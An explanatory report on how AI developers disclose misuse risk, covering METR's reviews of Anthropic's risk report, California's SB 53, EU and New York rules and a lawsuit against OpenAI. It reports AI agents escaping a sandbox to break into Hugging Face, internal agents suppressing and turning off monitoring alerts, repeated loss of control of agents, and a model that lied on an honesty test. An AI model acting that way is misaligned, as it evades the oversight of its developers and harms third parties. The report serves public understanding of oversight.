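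The number of exchanges doesn't show how much harm resulted. If one in a million had been a harmful request, the rate used in the earlier classifier example, there would have been about 133 harmful requests. The true rate could be far lower, because a company knows who its contractors are, or higher if some of them were assigned to write dangerous prompts. Outsiders can't determine the rate, or even confirm the number of exchanges, without the company's logs. A reviewer with access to the logs could do both, reading a sample of the exchanges and publishing the number of harmful ones without quoting any.

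Results from private weapons tests raise the same difficulty. A reader can check whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from the scores it gives, but not whether the questions were good or whether a redacted paragraph contains evidence against it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz. METR published reviews of the other two subjects. Neither review covered biological and chemical weapons, so the part of the report most relevant to misuse has the weakest outside check.

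### What METR found in the private version

METR's main finding concerns AI research, not misuse, but it shows what a reviewer can add by reading the private text alongside the public one.

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

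In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and they found that Anthropic's report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the research.

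The public sentence would be literally true whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97, and readers could not tell which it was. The same could easily happen with misuse. If a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that doubled novices' success rate, it could truthfully write "the model does not yet double novices' success" whether the improvement was 5% or 97%. A reviewer with the private estimate could say which without revealing anything about the task.

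METR's review also shows how slowly such corrections can arrive. It appeared 83 days after the report and 113 days after the date the report described, too late for a customer deciding in August whether to use a model.

METR also published a separate assessment the same day, which went further than checking Anthropic's text. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR added that it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers can examine part of the evidence, including an analysis of benchmark scores that gave a factor of 1.9. But METR also relied on other evidence, and wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

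Anthropic said it made the redactions because the removed information could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. Readers can't tell how much of the hidden evidence would hurt Anthropic's lead if disclosed, and how much might endanger everyone by speeding up rivals. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He suggests that Congress should obtain the full version.

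### Access, time and the right to publish

METR's two engagements on the August report had very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review, while *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the staffing of the larger assessment.

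| | Misalignment review, October | AI research assessment, November |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The internal risk report only | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | About two and a half full-time people for just over 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
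| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had stronger rights in the second case and still had to leave out much more, probably because it had seen more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The number of redactions is therefore a bad measure of a reviewer's freedom. The veto is the more worrying term, even though Anthropic didn't use it, because a company with a veto can block unfavourable reviews without readers knowing, so that they see only the reviews it tolerates. In the November work, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

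Reviewers can disagree publicly under such terms. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion in the February 2026 edition. A reviewer's record of published disagreements is some evidence that its agreement is credible.

Money can influence a reviewer without any explicit pressure. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluators should keep full editorial control, that AI companies should not own them, govern them or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions would still allow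 a flat fee, and a reviewer who hopes for another contract has some reason to be lenient. Publishing the fee and using more than one reviewer would help. The signatories want companies to use several organisations with expertise in different risks, and to let those organisations explain where their conclusions differ.

Reviewers also need enough access to find what the company didn't think to show them. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, according to Brinsa, but could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance. That may not matter much for measuring the pace of research, but it would be a serious gap in a review of misuse risk, because a reviewer who reads only the developer's results can't discover an attack that the developer's testers missed.

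GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends giving independent evaluators access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The paper covers seven design questions: scope, how evaluators gather information, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It also recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least once a quarter. The researchers argue that this arrangement allows deeper scrutiny and better security. Security matters for information hazards, and a reviewer could read dangerous answers on the company's own machines, so no copy would have to leave the company.

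But GovAI wants companies to start with monitoring of internal AI agents, security controls on those agents, and alignment. All three concern a company's own use of AI, so reviewing them wouldn't necessarily show how well the company stops outsiders from misusing its products. An embedded reviewer of misuse would need to see other things, such as a random sample of flagged conversations, requests the classifier missed, and appeals from biologists whose work it had blocked. The reviewer would also need to know biology, and METR's skill at measuring AI research doesn't qualify it to judge a virology protocol.

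Evaluators described as "embedded" don't necessarily get this kind of access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents AI companies, uses looser language. It agrees that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, but describes them as something for firms to use "where appropriate".

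### Government institutes as reviewers

Government testing institutes avoid some of these problems. They aren't funded by the developers they test, and they can work with classified knowledge about weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. McCaslin and colleagues name such institutes as possible attesters and note that some already publish results of dangerous capability tests.

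Their main audience is governments, though. The UK institute describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety. A minister can act on a confidential briefing, but a hospital or a journalist learns nothing from it. Governments may also have their own reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a domestic company or using a newly found hacking technique themselves. So an institute's test of a model shouldn't count as an attestation unless the institute also publishes what it saw and concluded, even if only in a few sentences.

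Any reviewer of misuse risk also needs a plan for findings that nobody should publish. If a reviewer discovers that a model the company wants to release the next day gives reliable help with a dangerous pathogen, a quarterly report is too slow, and attackers could learn from a public warning which model to use. GovAI recommends clear escalation mechanisms. For misuse, the reviewer's contract should name the executive who must respond and the government agency that the reviewer may contact if the executive does nothing. The company should not be able to block that contact.

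## What the law requires developers to publish

Almost everything in the reports described so far is voluntary, as are contracts between developers and outside reviewers. California's SB 53, the first US state law of its kind, made some of this reporting compulsory from 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must now publish a report with each release, and the biggest companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lets companies decide most of what both documents contain.

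### Which developers and which harms

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers". According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 7,900 years, so a company with 10,000 such chips would need nine and a half months. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

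The definition seems to count only the computing a company itself uses, so it wouldn't cover the e-mail company that fine-tunes a downloaded model. It also leaves out protein models like those in the filtering experiments, because the law applies only to models built for a wide range of tasks.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", which is much narrower than misuse risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

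The ransom gang's attack would probably fall outside this definition. If the gang's members direct the model at each step, people are overseeing the attack, so it doesn't count under SB 53, however much damage it does. An attack on a thousand hospitals by an agent that the gang leaves to act on its own might count. Fake sexual images, dating scams and propaganda campaigns rarely come near either threshold. A developer could therefore comply fully without mentioning most of the misuse in its own threat intelligence reports.

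SB 53 also excludes risks posed by information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles a marginal-risk test, but the comparison is stricter than in NIST's 2025 draft, which counts other AI models as existing tools. A developer can't use SB 53's exclusion to dismiss a dangerous answer on the grounds that an earlier model gave the same one.

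### Seven facts and four summaries

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A company with $400 million in revenue could meet these requirements in half a page, without describing any tests or safeguards.

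Large developers must add summaries of four things: their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their safety framework. They can put all of this in a system card. For the invented laboratory test, the whole passage might read:

"We assessed the model for biological weapons risk under our framework. It scored 62% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which is below our threshold. An outside organisation ran part of the test. We applied the safeguards our framework requires."

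This disclosure has something under each of the four headings, and a court might well accept it. But it leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to interpret the score, and it doesn't name the safeguards. The law encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but doesn't require them, so a standard like STREAM remains voluntary. The system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic go far beyond the legal minimum.

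The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased weights from theft. The company chooses the thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

What developers must publish depends heavily on what counts as a "substantially modified" model, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide this. A change to the filters around a model probably doesn't count, even though it can alter what users get within days. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a harder case. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark,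 compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its existing evaluations still applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

A company must publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to others for purposes other than developing or testing it. It doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally.

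### What only officials see

SB 53 sends some information to the public and some to the state.

| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Anyone |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Anyone |
| Summaries of risk assessments for released models | Large developers | Anyone |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
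| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The same office, within 15 days of discovery |
| Warnings from employees who work on these risks | The employees, if they choose | The state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues |

The public can't use California's public records law to get the state's copies of the last three. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each send the legislature and the governor an annual report containing only anonymised totals. A deployer could learn from these reports how many incidents frontier developers had reported, but not whether any involved the model it uses.

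Developers may also redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This makes the marked redaction from the ladder of disclosure a legal minimum in California. However, the rule seems to apply only to text that a developer removes from a document, so a developer could write a short summary that leaves out the failed tests without having to mark the omission.

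The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the unredacted version. The closest thing to a check is its protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, they can tell the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation.

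### Misleading statements and fines

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. This applies to any statement, whether in a system card, a blog post or an interview. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

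It is unclear how this applies to misuse reports. In the invented trial with 40 novices, the company could report "no statistically significant uplift" although its data were consistent with an uplift of 40 points. Suppose the task was a proxy for a step towards making a biological weapon, and the company cited the result as proof that its model was safe. The attorney general could argue that the reported result was true but misleading. The company might successfully respond that scientists use the phrase all the time.

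Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The section on fines mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that published no report would break the law without risking a fine under that section. Gallagher thinks the maximum is too low to deter a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion. The maximum fine would be about a seven-hundred-thousandth of that. A company found to have misled the public would probably worry more about its customers and investors than about the fine. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so if a false sentence stayed online for 100 days, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or many.

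### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned the wording of a safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as the company's first with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations.

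The system card describes several safeguards against misuse, including refusal training, monitoring, action against suspicious accounts, and identity checks for people who often use the riskiest functions. The accusation was about different safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability, and that OpenAI had released this one without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

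OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The model had not shown this autonomy in indirect tests, and the company's experts agreed. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify it.

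Several critics thought the wording was clear and went against OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said so publicly, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The system card gives the critics some support, because OpenAI wrote there that the hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But a model's autonomy can improve without reaching the level that would call for extra safeguards, so this doesn't prove OpenAI wrong.

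If the attorney general accused OpenAI of making a misleading statement about its compliance, the company could rely on SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a court would have to decide what the ambiguous sentence required. The court might also have to decide whether OpenAI's clarification was a material change, which would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

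The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no ruling or fine over the complaint appeared to be public.

More precise wording would have made the case easier to judge. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI published a framework that promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Today a company that did this would clearly risk a fine, whereas one that had promised only to "consider honesty" would not.

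Companies can also limit their legal risk by keeping voluntary commitments outside the document the law requires. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its more detailed, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Whether California can enforce one of Anthropic's promises therefore depends on which document it is in, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to the voluntary policy.

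### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was not misuse, since nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into another company. But it tested the part of SB 53 under which developers must report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
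2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The first three clearly didn't apply. The attack isn't known to have injured anyone, and there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. The agents got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

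The fourth is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had turned off its models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. OpenAI would have a better argument that the escape may not count as deceiving it, because its agents exploited an unknown flaw in a service that fetches software. Lawyers could also disagree about whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 therefore didn't clearly require a report.

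A later disclosure may fit the fourth definition better. OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, but meeting the definition would still require showing deception and a higher catastrophic risk.

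Even if the Hugging Face attack had met one of the definitions, OpenAI would have had to report it only to the Office of Emergency Services, in confidence. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. KQED contrasts this with California's rules on data breaches, under which hacked companies must disclose what happened. Other AI companies may have had similar incidents without telling anyone.

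The same gap affects misuse. If a customer used a model to steal $50 million from a bank, the theft would be far below the $1 billion threshold, so SB 53 would not require the developer to report it to the state or the public. The case might appear in a threat intelligence report if the developer chose to publish one.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State officials had to use other means to learn more. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November.

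The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the summary of the allegations at the start of the complaint cites SB 53, and news reports describe only unfair competition and nuisance claims. But the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could still use a violation of SB 53 as part of an unfair competition claim.

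Some of the allegations resemble conduct that SB 53 prohibits. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem found at every major AI lab, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

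The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek only fines. In this case he is also asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, repayment of money it obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. The fine under the older laws is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. But if a court counted every misled customer as a violation, 10,000 customers would bring the total to $25 million for each defendant.

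### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California's SB 53 does. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315. A company that releases one model across the country will probably write a single report that meets the strictest state's requirements.

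The EU's approach gives officials much more information than it gives the public. The Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice applies to signatories whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and sets no minimum revenue. These companies send the Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a model report. They publish summarised versions only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards.

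| Subject | SB 53: public | EU chapter: public summary | EU chapter: AI Office only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Summaries of assessments and results; general approach to thresholds | High-level description of results | How the developer ran and scored each relevant test, how it elicited performance, human baselines, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs |
| Safeguards | General approach; summary of steps taken under the framework | High-level description | All safety measures and their limitations |
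| Training data | Nothing | Nothing specific | High-level description of training methods and data |
| Deployer guidance | Intended uses and general restrictions | Nothing specific | How people use the model or are likely to use it |

The "SB 53" column combines the duties of all frontier developers with the extra ones for large developers. Separate rules fill some of the gaps. The EU's template and California's AB 2013 cover training data, and Annex XII covers information for companies that build on a model.

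The AI Office therefore receives much of what STREAM recommends including in the public report. In the invented example of the 62% result, the office's staff could see the experts' score and read some of the model's answers, while a hospital in Lyon might find only one sentence about the result in the public report.

The EU code's incident reporting is also faster and broader than California's. Signatories have five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one was hurt, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack fits the breach category better than it fits anything on California's list. However, the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. Incident reports go to officials, as in California.

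Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

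As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws.

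Others in Washington have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That September the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry that suggested it might use its own powers to displace state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) records the objections of 24 state attorneys general. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them.

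SB 53 does not apply where Congress validly overrides it. The law also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, but only for incident reports. A developer that met such a standard would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under SB 53.

Courts could weaken the state laws too. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj points out that companies could reuse the constitutional arguments from xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013 against later transparency laws. If judges accept that requiring a summary of training data compels speech or takes a company's trade secrets, a developer could try the same arguments against having to publish a summary of its weapons tests. The trade secrets argument would be harder to win against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

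## Arguments for and against compulsory publication

California and the EU require developers to publish information about their models' risks, and New York will do so from January. The debate is now about whether such laws do any good and whether they should require more. Supporters expect companies to publish only what suits them unless the law requires more. Opponents think a legal duty to publish helps attackers, burdens honest companies or, in the United States, violates companies' right to free speech.

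### Why silence doesn't give a company away

Compulsory publication would be unnecessary if readers could treat silence as bad news. Suppose five companies have safeguards that stop 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of attacks, and readers know these figures but not which company each belongs to. Readers initially assume each company is average, at 70%, so the two best companies gain by publishing. The three silent companies now average 60%, so the one at 70% publishes too. The remaining two average 55%, so the one at 60% publishes, and the last company's silence reveals its result. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

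Inferring bad results from a company's silence works poorly for misuse reports because silence has too many innocent explanations. The company may be withholding a result to protect its safeguards, or may never have run the test. Companies also test against different attacks, so a 90% result at one may be worse than a 70% result at another. A duty to publish each result, or to state that there is none, rules out some of the innocent explanations for silence.

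Companies can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company runs five independent tests, each with a 40% chance of an alarming result. It has a 92% chance of getting at least one alarming result, but it also has a 91% chance of getting at least two reassuring ones, and it can publish only those.

Supporters of SB 53 could point to the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. A working group that advised California on AI policy used this example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the bill's September hearing, cites it as a reason to make AI companies disclose risks at release.

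The analysis also quotes Anthropic, the only frontier developer on its list of supporters. Anthropic argued that without the law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It had an interest in saying so, because it already published most of what the bill required and the law would bind its rivals. The argument still holds for any company that would rather publish but fears falling a few weeks behind a competitor that doesn't.

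Publication also lets outsiders find problems, and companies that publish nothing avoid the resulting criticism. Simula's reviewers, for example, examined Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and criticised a background security measure that reduced performance on advanced tasks without users being explicitly told.

Supporters also hope that common formats will let readers compare companies. This is an argument for a stronger law than California's, which lets each company choose its own tests, thresholds and layout.

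### What the transparency index shows

The broadest evidence on voluntary reporting comes from a yearly index by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the enforcement of usage rules. A company gets one point for each indicator it discloses adequately, so the score measures openness, not safety. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then reply, and their replies raised the average score by almost ten points.

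The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two scores aren't comparable, so the drop doesn't show that companies became much more secretive. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter.

The companies changed too. Four newcomers scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been

(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49,

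so the newcomers account for about half of the fall. Among the nine companies scored in both years, seven went down and two went up.

The evidence that cooperation is declining is better. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, and only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined didn't regard itself as an AI developer, and another was too busy.

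The index is most useful here for the items that bear on misuse.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |

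"Risk" in the index includes problems such as bias, so even the four companies that reported risk tests may have written little about misuse. The contrast between the first and third rows is still striking. Capability scores help to sell a model, but Wan and colleagues point out that publishing risk results could lead to lawsuits.

IBM scored 95 on the index, so near-complete disclosure is possible. But IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build, and a company with a more dangerous model has more to withhold. The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

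Voluntary pressure has had some effect. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators because the Foundation Model Transparency Index researchers asked for it. A year later, many of those companies declined to take part, and nobody could require them to. The index's 2025 edition, the latest as of early December 2026, came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

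### Reports that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a short card in April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager" and told Fortune that it lacked key results, such as whether testers had got the model to give bioweapon instructions. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its tests, or might be holding the results until the model was no longer a "preview", but outsiders couldn't tell which.

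OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*) and published a card the following month.

A later case shows that a law doesn't necessarily close the gap. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, two months after SB 53 took effect, but its system card covered only Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the world's best model for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro. The post's evidence doesn't establish the claim in its title, because OpenAI could have tested Pro without publishing the results. SB 53 required a separate report only if Pro counts as a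 new or substantially modified model. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't if Pro is the same model as Thinking with more computing time for each answer, even though an attacker would get better help from Pro.

Products built on models have even less documentation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the AI agents in a recent index had their own system cards.

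Critics picked these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often reports are late or missing. Several of them, however, involved a leading company's best model, for which a missing report matters most. Voluntary reporting has produced some long and useful documents, but not reliably by the day of release, when customers start to depend on the model.

### Attackers and business secrets

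Opponents of SB 53 feared that the disclosures it required would help attackers. A July 2025 draft required companies to describe their tests and security "in specific detail". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups compared this to a bank posting online where its cameras are and what routines its guards follow, according to *SB 53* (2025), a committee analysis for the July hearing. The legislature then reduced the detail required, and the final law lets companies redact what they publish.

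Some disclosure about security seems safe. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index explained how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

Even a general statement can help an attacker choose a target, though. Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 40% of attacks. The third company would keep its figure secret if it could, and if the law made it publish, attackers would learn which company to target. They could also find out by testing all three, but a hospital choosing a supplier would find that harder. Publication would put pressure on the third company to improve, so whether it does more good than harm depends on how quickly the company can do so. California's working group thought companies could safely publish general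 details about risks, but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those who can fix them. That works for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but if the weights can be downloaded, there may be no way to fix the vulnerability.

The trade groups wanted companies to be exempt from disclosing confidential information, instead of having to justify each redaction. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, argued that even the justification could reveal a company's strategy. This seems unlikely if the justification is as general as "a commercially valuable testing method". Without a justification, readers couldn't tell a secret test from one that never took place. The trade groups have a stronger case for withholding methods than results, since a rival can't use the number of attacks that got past a filter to build a better product.

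### Who can afford to comply

Chamber of Progress also argued that planning for every conceivable misuse would take startups' time away from useful work. The cost depends mostly on what the law requires. A laboratory trial like the $1.9 million one described earlier would cost 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 19% for one that earns $10 million. SB 53 does not require such a trial. The index gives a rough idea of the paperwork involved, since it gave companies four to six weeks to report on all 100 indicators and seven did.

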